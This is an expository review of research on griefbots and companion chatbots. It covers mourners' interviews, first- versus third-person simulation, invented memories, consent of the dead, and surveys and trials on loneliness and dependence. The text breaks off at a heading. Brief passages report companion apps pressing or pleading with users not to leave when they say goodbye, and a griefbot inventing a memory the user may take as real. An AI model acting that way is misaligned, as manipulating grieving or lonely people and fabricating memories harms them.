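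Simulations also differ in whether they can produce new sentences. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, distinguish generative systems, which can, from retrieval systems, which only present existing material. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2018 chatbot of his father was a retrieval system that answered questions with quotations from his father's papers. A generative system can respond to anything, but it may misrepresent the person it simulates.

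Generative systems can also work from very little source material. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes how Project December simulated the author's dead father from a dozen or so of his emails and letters and a 100-word description of him. Some replies were apt enough to make the author feel more empathy for him. Others sounded like a news report, with phrases such as "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years".

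### Ten mourners and the roles they gave a chatbot

Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten people who had turned to chatbots on their own initiative. One had programmed his own, and the other nine used Replika or Project December. Five had the chatbot play the person who had died (three fathers, a fiancée and a half-sister). Of the other five, three treated it as a friend, one as a romantic partner and one as both.

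People who simulated a dead relative often wanted a conversation they had never managed to have. One man had not been close to his father and wondered what his father would have said if he had been open to talking. He found the exchange "strangely therapeutic" and was touched when the simulation offered to pray for him, as his father would have done. A woman who talked to a simulation of her father late at night felt that it helped her find answers her friends and family couldn't give her.

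The man who had programmed his own chatbot also let his daughter talk to it on special days. She had never met her grandfather, so the griefbot was starting a bond with him rather than continuing one. After talking to it, she would ask her father about things the simulation couldn't explain.

Chatbots also let mourners talk about their loss as often as they wanted. Several people felt pressure to recover on schedule or worried about boring their families. A widower who felt alone despite a busy office and five siblings made a Replika chatbot his girlfriend, and believes it saved his life. With its encouragement, he began visiting his parents for coffee, went back to restaurants and made new friends. His account fits the idea that a companion chatbot can help people reconnect with others, though some of his recovery might have come with time anyway.

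Many of the mourners said that they still valued their human relationships and that the chatbot complemented them, although the researchers had worried that mourners would withdraw from other people. Scientific American reports Xygkou as saying that the mourners rated the bots more highly than even close friends, but the published interviews are more mixed. The woman who simulated her father said that talking to friends and family was more effective, and most participants preferred a human therapist when they needed professional help.

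The technology often disappointed people. One man's Replika lost track of a conversation within two sentences, and another's began acting as though it was angry with him for no reason he could find. He had wanted to talk about his feelings but had to deal with what he called technical issues. Xygkou and colleagues suggest that such a glitch could cause a crisis in someone who depended on the chatbot.

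Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most of the ten participants had used their chatbots for less than a year, as a transitional stage while their grief was most intense. This is mildly reassuring about dependence, but the researchers did not follow people until they stopped. They also recruited only people who were already using chatbots for grief, which they acknowledge may be why they met nobody who had failed to connect with one. Some of their questions invited positive answers, such as whether the chatbot had said anything that made the person feel better.

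### Correcting the simulation and idealising the dead

For *Remember You*, Yifan Li and Xingyu Lan of Fudan University interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation for at least a month. Thirteen had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, which they had to set up themselves to simulate a particular person.

Users chose from the start how to portray the person who had died. One woman told the chatbot about her grandmother's warm memories and youthful regrets but left out anything the family would consider shameful. Another wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend had fallen in love. Some used old recordings to recreate the person's voice, which could take a lot of time and technical effort.

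When the chatbot sounded wrong, people tended to correct it and carry on. One woman told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man attributed the chatbot's forgetfulness to his uncle's advanced age. Over time, such corrections would make the simulation match the user's picture of the dead person more closely, whether or not that picture was accurate.

When users help to shape a chatbot's personality, the comfort they draw from settling unfinished business with it is harder to interpret. The woman whose simulated grandmother seemed to forgive her felt better, though she knew the forgiveness wasn't real. If she had helped to shape the chatbot's personality, she was in a sense partly forgiving herself. The experience could still be worthwhile, since mourners who write to the dead or speak to an empty chair also have to imagine the answer.

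Several users' memories of the dead person seemed to change. One felt that chatting had strengthened vague memories of her grandmother. The chatbot works from whatever the user has entered, so it keeps returning to the same events, and these may crowd out other memories. Another woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern and stubborn side because she didn't want him to be like that. People also idealise the dead without a chatbot, and Li and Lan had no comparison group, so they can't tell how much the technology added.

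### A memory that may never have happened

One granddaughter showed an old photograph to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that the granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this and, because she could no longer ask her grandmother, couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

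Language models readily produce plausible details, so the chatbot almost certainly invented the story unless she had told it about the scarf. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a later paper in which the University of Oxford philosopher Helena Ward names this kind of effect "mnemonic distortion".

The scarf story shows that a griefbot can make someone doubt their memory. It doesn't show that the woman formed a false memory, because she was suspicious straight away. Researchers could test for false memories by asking mourners to write down what they remember about several occasions, once before they first use a griefbot and again some months later. A comparison group could spend the same time looking at photographs.

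People also knowingly made new memories with simulations of the dead. One man sent his simulated grandfather recent photographs of his village and felt that their relationship was continuing, as if his grandfather were still alive. Such a memory is less deceptive than an invented childhood scene, but it could make the end of the physical relationship harder to accept.

Most of the 26 users were wary of relying on the chatbot too much. One man feared that if he truly treated it as his friend, he might be hurt a second time when he was reminded that it was only an AI. Illogical replies and factual errors often reminded users of this. As language models make fewer obvious mistakes, users may lose this unintended safeguard against relying on the chatbot too much.

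### Speaking as the dead or about them

Manning and colleagues tested one of the seven design choices directly. Sixteen people aged 22 to 50 described someone they had lost, then had two text conversations with a chatbot, each about 20 minutes long, in random order. In one, the chatbot spoke as the dead person, with lines such as "I remember when we went to the beach together." In the other, it talked about the person as a family archivist might.

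Participants generally preferred the first-person version and found it more believable. One woman said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. Another remembered that her grandmother had promised to visit her after death, and thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise.

A few people felt differently. One found the first-person version "almost too real" and was more comfortable with a chatbot that didn't seem to be impersonating her mother. Another found the third-person version's long descriptions closer to the truth, because her grandmother had always talked at her rather than with her.

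The third-person version also created less distance than its designers intended. Several people began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as someone speaking about their relative. A third-person voice may therefore not stop users from treating a griefbot as the dead person.

### Why tone mattered more than facts

People cared most about whether the chatbot sounded like the person who had died. One man's chatbot had the correct facts about his stepfather, but he lost interest after it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. A woman accepted being called "mija", a Spanish endearment, but other Spanish phrases bothered her because her grandmother didn't say them. Another woman complained that the replies read like emails when she was used to quick, affectionate texts.

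Xygkou and colleagues also found that mourners forgave factual errors as long as the emotional connection felt right. But Manning's participants may have had few chances to notice errors. The chatbot had only the information they had given the researchers, and they often asked it about things they themselves had never known or had forgotten. Li and Lan's participants used their chatbots for months, and factual errors often disturbed them.

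The preference for tone over accuracy also makes false memories more of a concern. The story about the scarf was convincing because it sounded like something the woman's grandmother would say. If people trust a griefbot because its tone is familiar, improving the tone could make its false memories harder to spot.

### Fear of relying on it

Many participants who had enjoyed the first-person version worried about the effects of regular use. One man thought he might grow fonder of it over several months and not like the person he became. More often, participants worried about other people. One woman found the conversation deeply meaningful but feared that her brother, who was still asking how their grandmother could have done this to him, would become addicted to looking for an answer.

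No participant used a griefbot for more than one session, so these fears are not evidence that griefbots cause dependence. Manning and colleagues suggest that people were partly repeating general anxieties about AI. Still, participants who liked the first-person version were often the ones who could imagine overusing it, which suggests that making a griefbot more comforting may also make it harder to stop using.

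Conditions in the study were also safer than they would be at home, because an operator read every reply before sending it, though the operator edited replies only lightly and seldom asked for new ones. By contrast, Christi Angel, a practising Christian who used a commercial simulation of her dead partner, received a message telling her that he was "in hell". In the study, checking meant that each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, which may have made the conversations feel stilted.

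The 16 participants had volunteered to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost. The paper lists ten of them as choosing a grandparent, though its text describes one of these ten as talking to her mother in one place and to her sister in another. Losing a grandparent can be very painful, but it rarely changes daily life as much as losing a partner or a child does. The researchers did not measure grief symptoms before or after the conversations.

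### Whether early grief is the best or worst time

At least 13 of Manning's 16 participants had lost the person two or more years earlier, so the study provides little evidence about the first months of grief. Xygkou thinks a griefbot is most useful in that early period, when people may feel unable to cope. The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor told Scientific American that people in the first shock of loss are especially vulnerable.

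O'Connor argues that the brain encodes a loving relationship as everlasting, so grieving involves slowly learning that the person has gone. Soon after a death, people may feel certain that the person who died is still present, and in one study about a third felt that the dead person had contacted them. A lifelike chatbot could strengthen that feeling. The risk would be greater if the company programmed it to plead with users not to leave, as some companion apps do.

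Robert Neimeyer, a grief therapist who worked with Xygkou on the interviews, is more concerned about people with an anxious attachment style, who are persistently insecure about their relationships. He estimates that they make up 7% to 10% of bereaved people, and thinks they are the most likely to use a griefbot addictively.

Both views are plausible, and they could be right about different people. At least four of the ten mourners whom Xygkou and colleagues interviewed were talking to a chatbot within about two months of the death, and described it as helpful. But people whom a griefbot had left more confused or distressed would have been less likely to answer an advertisement for the study. A trial could provide better evidence by giving some people access soon after a death and others six months later.

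### No controlled trial yet

In one follow-up study, Manevich and Haber report that people who wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead person had more symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. This is a reason for caution, since griefbots might prolong grief, but wanting such a bond is different from having one. People who are grieving most intensely may also be the most likely to want it, which would produce the same result even if griefbots were harmless.

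Only a controlled trial could separate these explanations. It would need to measure grief on a scale such as the PG-13-R, follow people for months and compare the griefbot with another activity, such as writing letters to the dead person. Hatherley and colleagues think simulations could be useful in therapy, but accept that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether simulations help, harm or do nothing.

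There is much more evidence on other kinds of bereavement care. Sangeeta Ahluwalia of RAND Health and her colleagues reviewed 169 randomised trials for the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, as HealthDay (2026) reports. They found moderate-strength evidence that individual psychotherapy improves grief, grief disorder and depression, and low-strength evidence that expert-led support groups and extra contact with health professionals improve depression.

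The other approaches included self-help, peer support, and writing, music and art therapy. Their results conflicted, showed no benefit or were too weak to support a conclusion. Many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias, and only 15 trials included children.

The approaches most similar to a griefbot are therefore among those with the weakest evidence. A mourner typically uses a griefbot alone, as with self-help, and types messages to the dead person, as in some writing therapies. Dozens of trials have not settled whether such methods work, so a few sets of interviews can't show whether griefbots do. A griefbot could also do harm indirectly, if someone with prolonged grief disorder used it instead of seeking psychotherapy.

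Research on digital tools that don't simulate anyone is further along than research on griefbots. Eisma, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief*, cite a randomised trial in which the app reduced bereaved parents' symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress in the short term. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* (2025), Welzel, Pabst and colleagues randomised 177 people aged 60 or over with symptoms of prolonged grief to an online self-help programme or an active control. The University of Oxford is testing a therapist-assisted online treatment with 46 people. Griefbot researchers could recruit for similar trials.

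### A planned trial of AI and grief writing

Peking University has registered a trial that comes closer to testing a chatbot. Tundra Space's *AI-GF-GNW on Prolonged Grief Reactions*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a plan to recruit 126 bereaved Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 19 who have symptoms of prolonged grief but not the full disorder. In May 2026, the registry listed the trial as not yet recruiting, with completion due a year later.

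The researchers will randomly assign each participant to one of three groups:

- Guided writing with AI feedback: participants write for at least 20 minutes in each of three sessions over six days. They describe the death in the first session, its bad effects in the second and any positive effects in the third. A language model responds once to each piece.
- Guided writing without feedback: participants follow the same instructions, but see only a notice that they have submitted their writing successfully.
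- Free writing: participants write about their loss on the same schedule without detailed guidance.

Comparing the two guided groups should show whether the AI's response adds anything to the writing. The model won't play the dead person, and participants can't hold a conversation with it, so the result won't apply directly to griefbots. But researchers could easily adapt the design by adding a group of adults who receive a reply in the voice of the person they are writing to, and comparing this with a reply from an ordinary AI assistant.

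### Griefbots under a therapist's supervision

Hatherley and colleagues argue that griefbots could have a place in grief therapy, but they call for research first and don't recommend that therapists use them now. To distinguish therapeutic use from private use, they imagine a man called Eric whose mother has died of cancer. If Eric makes a simulation of her by himself and finds it comforting, he is a consumer. If he begins to spend hours a day with it and a therapist helps him stop, the simulation is a problem for therapy to solve. It becomes a therapeutic tool only if the therapist suggests it, asks Eric to keep a journal of how he feels during and after each conversation, and discusses the journal with him.

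A therapist could introduce the simulation gradually:

1. The patient writes a letter to the dead person.
2. The patient speaks to an empty chair and imagines the replies.
3. The patient talks to a simulation, which supplies the replies.
4. The therapist reduces the sessions until the patient no longer needs them.

Each of the first three steps makes the dead person feel more present, so the therapist can stop if the patient becomes too distressed. Therapists already avoid the empty-chair exercise with some people, such as those with delusions or severe traumatic stress, and the same people should probably not use a griefbot.

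A simulation's replies would be less predictable than the ones patients imagine. An unexpected reply could give them a new perspective on the relationship, or it could hurt them, as one hurt Christi Angel. One alternative is "deepfake therapy", in which software gives the therapist the dead person's face during a video session. The therapist controls every word, but the patient does not help create the simulation.

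Making a griefbot could itself be therapeutic. Hatherley and colleagues compare it to drawing the dead person or filling a memory box, because the mourner has to decide how that person spoke and which contradictions in their character to keep. Current services often offer a menu of ready-made personality traits, which gives the mourner few such decisions to make. The evidence for art therapy after bereavement is also weak, according to the review of 169 trials, so the comparison makes a benefit plausible but gives little reason to expect a large one.

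### The objection that griefbots prolong grief

Critics fear that griefbots let people avoid facing a death, and some members of the public share this concern. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 university-educated people in Guangdong for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*. They did not select participants for having used a griefbot. Participants thought that the sense of a dead person's continued presence could both comfort mourners and keep them trapped in the past.

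Hatherley and colleagues reply that people often object to griefbots because they seem unnatural, yet accept antidepressants for grieving patients. They argue that a treatment should be judged by whether it works. This answers the complaint about naturalness well, but it doesn't remove the worry about avoidance. Griefbots also haven't gone through the kind of controlled trials that antidepressants went through before doctors could prescribe them.

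A related objection is that griefbots deceive people. Defenders answer that users are engaging in make-believe, much as readers cry over a character they know is fictional. Most accounts from users support this. A man who simulated his late fiancée said he knew intellectually that it wasn't her, but that emotions are not intellectual.

It can be hard to keep treating the chatbot as make-believe, though. Rebecca Nolan was building a chatbot of her dead father when she learned that her mother was dying. She was wary of the project, but part of her hoped that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. A therapist might notice such a hope and discuss it, but someone using a commercial service alone would have to notice it themselves.

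Companies may also profit from keeping mourners attached. Hatherley and colleagues point out that drug companies have similar incentives, which regulation can manage. However, regulators can weigh a drug's known benefits against its risk of addiction, while the benefits of griefbots and their risk of addiction are both unknown. A company could also close its service, and mourners would lose the simulation. Users of companion apps have already grieved for chatbots they lost.

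### Consent of the dead

A dead person can't agree to a simulation or correct it, so making one may violate their privacy or dignity. Getting permission before they die would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the simulation represents them fairly. They may have left too few messages to build an accurate one, or accuracy may conflict with what the mourner needs. For example, a therapist might want a simulation of an abusive parent to leave out the parent's hostile language so that the patient can work towards forgiveness.

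Hatherley and colleagues reply that actors who play historical figures also take liberties, and nobody expects them to be perfectly faithful. Private therapy aims to support the mourner, not to produce a replica. The comparison is reasonable in that setting because hardly anyone else sees the performance.

A court has more reason than a therapist to care whether a simulation says what the dead person would have said. In 2025, an avatar of Chris Pelkey, who had been shot dead in Arizona, delivered a statement of forgiveness at his killer's sentencing. His sister had written the statement, which she said reflected what he would have wanted to say and not her own feelings. The judge praised it. His sister may well have been right, but nobody could check.

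Relatives may also disagree about griefbots. Some of Manning's participants wondered who should be allowed to create one or talk to it, since what comforts one person might seem to another like an insult to the dead. People could settle some of these disputes by leaving instructions. One speaker quoted in the University of Virginia's *How AI Is Changing the Way Humans Grieve* expects more interest in legally binding directives about the use of a person's likeness or voice after death, and would be "vehemently opposed" to her own family simulating her.

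Consent could be even harder to handle when the person being simulated is still alive. Manevich and Haber imagine a chatbot that simulates someone with dementia as they were before the illness. The person would keep their legal rights but might no longer be able to exercise them, and relatives might come to prefer talking to the simulation over visiting the person. Nobody seems to have built a chatbot for this purpose, though a family could already improvise one.

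Improvised griefbots are also hard to regulate. Some scholars have suggested treating griefbots as medical devices that only a professional could prescribe. That might work for services that openly sell simulations of the dead, such as Project December. It would be much harder to apply to Replika or a general chatbot, which people can get to imitate a dead relative with a few paragraphs of description. A rule limited to openly sold griefbots would not have covered most of the people Li and Lan interviewed.

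## Surveys of people who use companion chatbots

Lonelier people are more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and people who use one heavily tend to see slightly less of other people. Most of these links are small. Trials lasted weeks and mostly gave chatbots to people who hadn't asked for one, so surveys are the main source of evidence on people who chose a companion and kept it for months or years. But surveys can rarely show whether the chatbot changed anything.

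### How common companion use is

The most quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology and supports banning AI companions for minors. It surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and more than half did so at least a few times a month.

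The survey's figure probably overstates how many teenagers have an ongoing relationship with a chatbot. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this could include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, one of the survey's authors, told Education Week (2025) that the figure was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with general assistants.

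Narrower survey questions produce lower figures. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers American teenagers in autumn 2025, and its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers adults in February 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people worldwide, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

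| People surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers, spring 2025 | an AI companion, at least once | 72% |
| US teenagers, spring 2025 | AI companions for social interaction or relationships | about a third |
| US teenagers, autumn 2025 | chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
| US teenagers, autumn 2025 | chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| US adults, February 2026 | chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
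| US adults, February 2026 | chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| US AI users aged 9 to 17, March 2026 | AI for discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Young people worldwide, 2026 | having an AI companion | 33% |

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional reasons can differ severalfold depending on how the question is worded. In the March 2026 survey, the share of teenagers who had discussed feelings or problems with AI works out at roughly 35% to 44%, depending on age. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice, from a few months earlier, was 12%. The March question was broader, since people can talk about a problem without seeking support, and children could also report doing so less than once a month. Surveys of adults vary too. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts significant emotional or social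 use at 27% of American adults who are online.

Most young users seem to treat AI as an addition to human relationships. In the March survey, 56% of children said they would take a personal problem first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend, and only 5% to a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have one.

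### Loneliness and use at a single moment

In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The organization warns against reading this as cause and effect. The comparison also covers all uses of AI, including homework help and search summaries. More relevantly, 45% of the lonelier AI users had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of other AI users.

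Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford studied users of Character.AI, a service where people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Their paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that 1,131 people took part and 244 of them donated their chat transcripts.

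People who used the chatbots more intensely had higher well-being overall. Among those with few friends or relatives to confide in, however, intense use was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using the service. The positive overall link may partly come from the intensity scale, which covers time spent but also whether people are proud to say they use chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Cheerful people may agree more readily with such statements.

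People who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also had lower well-being, although confiding in another person usually goes with higher well-being. The researchers suspect this is because chatbots fail to reciprocate or to respond well to emotional conversations. It could also be that people in distress have more to confide.

Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but slightly over half used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. More than 80% of the donated chat sessions focused on emotional and social support. About a fifth of participants donated these chats, and they may have been unusual. Still, a survey that asks only for someone's main reason could miss a lot of emotional use.

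Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A one-time survey can't support that claim, because people may have been lonely before they started using chatbots.

### Sorting users into types

Some researchers sort users into types because an average can hide that some people benefit while others become dependent. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Three-quarters named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Sahandi and Banks used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group people with similar patterns of answers about how useful and enriching the AI was, how in tune with it they felt, whether it could have feelings and how much it had become part of them.

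| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness (1–7) | Closeness and care (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The profiles explained 34% of the variation in closeness and care but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet an immediate need for connection without resolving a wider lack of it. But the 34% may partly reflect overlap between the measures. The questions on closeness and care asked how talking to the AI affected those feelings, and the researchers had grouped people using answers that included how close they felt to the AI.

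The most attached users were the least lonely, contrary to the stereotype of a lonely person absorbed in a chatbot, but this profile included only about 30 people. The AI may have made them less lonely, or people with good relationships may form warm bonds more easily. Even this group rated the AI's capacity for feelings at only 3.94 out of 7 on average, so people can evidently become close to a companion without being convinced that it has feelings.

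These profiles are also closer to points on a scale than to distinct kinds of people, since users who scored high on one measure mostly scored high on the others. Six profiles fit best by one standard statistical criterion, but Sahandi and Banks kept five because the sixth only split existing groups.

Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier typology in which they sorted companion chatbot users into seven groups, including "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Lonely Light" and "Fulfilled Dependent". The names suggest that a light user can be lonely and a dependent user can be satisfied. They used loneliness and problematic use to form the groups, so the groups aren't independent evidence that a particular pattern of use causes either. A typology based on a single survey also can't establish which users a chatbot has helped, because that would require knowing how they were before they used it.

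### Does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people several times, so they can check which change came first. Suppose Dana, the invented participant from earlier, feels lonelier in March and is talking to a chatbot more by July. That would suggest that loneliness led her to the chatbot. If she started chatting more before she felt lonelier, the chatbot might have contributed to her loneliness.

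Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence that turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and that loneliness predicts turning to AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least once, 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

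People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose use increased also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection.

The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, since the first effect appeared with both measures and the second with only one. The broader measure could have missed a harmful effect, because it was more stable and may be slow to show a modest change. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, but in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes the finding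 that chatbots make people lonelier as the more surprising and important of the two.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events and found that a break-up predicted less social connection four months later, but not more chatbot use. This makes break-ups a less likely explanation for why heavier users ended up lonelier in the trial by Fang and colleagues, though surveys four months apart could miss a few weeks of heavy use.

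### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues tested displacement more directly in their later study, *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, 108 of whom had stopped using the platform. The researchers measured engagement by how intensely people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

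If companions displace other people and this harms users, more engaged users should spend less time with others and feel worse as a result. For intensity of use, the calculation was as follows:

1. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
2. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being, after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier.
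3. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives an indirect association of about −0.02.

The results for companionship and confiding were almost the same. All three were statistically significant, but an effect of −0.02 is tiny. The well-being score runs from 1 to 7, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would score about 0.03 points lower by this route. A difference of three standard deviations in intensity would correspond to only about a tenth of a point.

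Intensity at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later (−0.03, not significant), and intensity at follow-up was not significantly related to well-being once the researchers accounted for in-person time (−0.06, p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being. The indirect association through in-person contact (−0.02) is weaker than the direct one (−0.06), so taken at face value, reduced contact would account for less than a third of the total. The direct association may be zero, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that it is.

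The year between surveys also helps less than it seems to, because the calculation takes engagement, in-person time and well-being all from the second survey. The only question about in-person time was in that survey, so nobody can tell whether that time fell. An event between the surveys, such as friends moving away, could also account for the whole pattern.

The researchers tried to address the timing problem by simulating people's possible chatbot use between the surveys. The association between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as simulated use approached people's use at the start. If chatbots cause harm, earlier use should predict later well-being, but that association was weaker than the one for later use.

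63% of participants didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who did return had used chatbots less intensely at the start and had lower well-being. The average belonging scores, 4.50 in the first survey and 3.82 in the second, aren't directly comparable because the first includes everyone and the second includes only those who returned. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't remove differences they didn't measure.

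The study is more informative about how use develops. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how many already gave companionship as their main reason. This fits the idea that reliance can grow out of use that began for other reasons. However, everyone had used Character.AI for at least a month before joining, and half had used it for more than a year. Much of the growth in reliance may therefore have happened before the study began. The sample also excluded people who tried a companion and quickly gave up.

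### Early signs of problematic use

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) studied who later has trouble controlling their AI use. They drew on a five-week trial of 149 adults by Chandra and colleagues, in which some people talked to a chatbot about personal matters every day. A year later, 114 of the participants answered questions about problematic use, such as whether AI interfered with their tasks or sleep.

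Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged 4 or more. People with mental health conditions were less likely to return, so the study may have missed some of those most at risk.

The best early predictor of problematic use was a strong motivation to use AI. People one standard deviation more motivated than average at the end of the trial scored about 0.37 points higher on problematic use a year later. Each of the four motives measured (escape, social contact, entertainment and practical help) predicted problematic use, but the sample was too small to establish whether some mattered more than others. People with any wish to use AI for company or escape scored about half a point higher than those with none.

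Loneliness at the start did not predict problematic use, but people who were lonelier at follow-up reported more of it at that time. Problematic use might have made them lonelier, or recent loneliness might have led them to use AI more. Suh and colleagues regard their results on personal characteristics as inconclusive because small effects would have been hard to detect. Older participants did report more problematic use, which does not fit the common assumption that it mainly affects young people.

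The purpose of people's AI use seemed to matter more than its frequency. Emotional use accounted for about 60% of the link between motivation and problematic use, and frequency for 18%. The pattern was the same even among people who had mainly wanted practical help. Suh and colleagues suggest that the danger is drifting towards emotional use, which would fit the theory that people become dependent without intending to. However, they acknowledge that they measured emotional use only at follow-up, so they didn't observe any drift.

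The two questionnaires may also overlap. Using a chatbot "to manage my feelings" counted as emotional use, and the problematic use scale was designed partly to identify people who turn to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Someone who uses a chatbot to calm down could therefore score higher on both without having lost control of their chatbot use.

The follow-up compared the groups people had been assigned to in the trial, so this evidence doesn't depend on their own choices. A year after the trial, those who had been told to have daily personal conversations showed no more problematic use than those who had used AI as usual. They were somewhat lonelier, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

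### Separating cause from selection

Three explanations could account for most of these findings, and more than one may be true. They predict different results if researchers follow people over time or take their chatbots away.

| Explanation | Following people over time | Taking the chatbot away |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people seek out chatbots | loneliness rises before use does | loneliness stays the same, or rises if the chatbot was helping |
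| Chatbots make people lonelier | use rises before loneliness does | loneliness falls |
| Another event causes both | both change after the event | loneliness stays the same |

A better panel study would recruit people before they start using a companion and measure their use, loneliness and time with others every week or two. Researchers could then compare each person with their own usual level, so that lasting differences between sociable and solitary people wouldn't distort the result. Events that the survey didn't ask about still could, so taking the chatbot away from randomly chosen users is a stronger test.

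The trial in which Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants comes closest to such a test. The gap in social contact between people who stopped using them for two weeks and those who stopped for one day widened over the two weeks, while their working hours didn't differ reliably. In an exploratory analysis, both time spent socialising and satisfaction with it after one week partly explained the later fall in loneliness, and satisfaction seemed to matter more.

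People's own accounts were more mixed. About 42% of the comments from the two-week group described better social interactions, and another 42% described little or no change. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. Chatbots may therefore displace social contact more through many small changes in how people use their attention than by taking the place of a friend.

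These participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, so a similar trial with companion users is still needed. Taking away a companion that someone relies on could cause distress, and people who expected that might refuse to take part. Researchers could instead pay a random half of willing users to cut their time with the companion by a set amount, and monitor them for distress. If those users saw their friends more and became less lonely than the other half, that would be much stronger evidence of displacement than any survey so far.

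## Forum posts, app changes and audits of companion apps

When a company changes or closes a companion chatbot, some users write about it as they would about a death. Several popular companion apps respond to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay. The evidence for both comes mainly from the apps' replies and from posts on Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums. Researchers can use this material to study people who chose a companion for themselves and to look back at the weeks before an unexpected event, but they learn much less about users who never post.

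Most users of companion apps don't post about them on forums. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, report that the largest Replika forum has about 82,000 members, while the app has around 30 million users. That is fewer than three members for every thousand users, and many members probably only read. Yuan and colleagues expect those who post to be more engaged than other users and less worried about stigma.

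### Posts about depending on Replika

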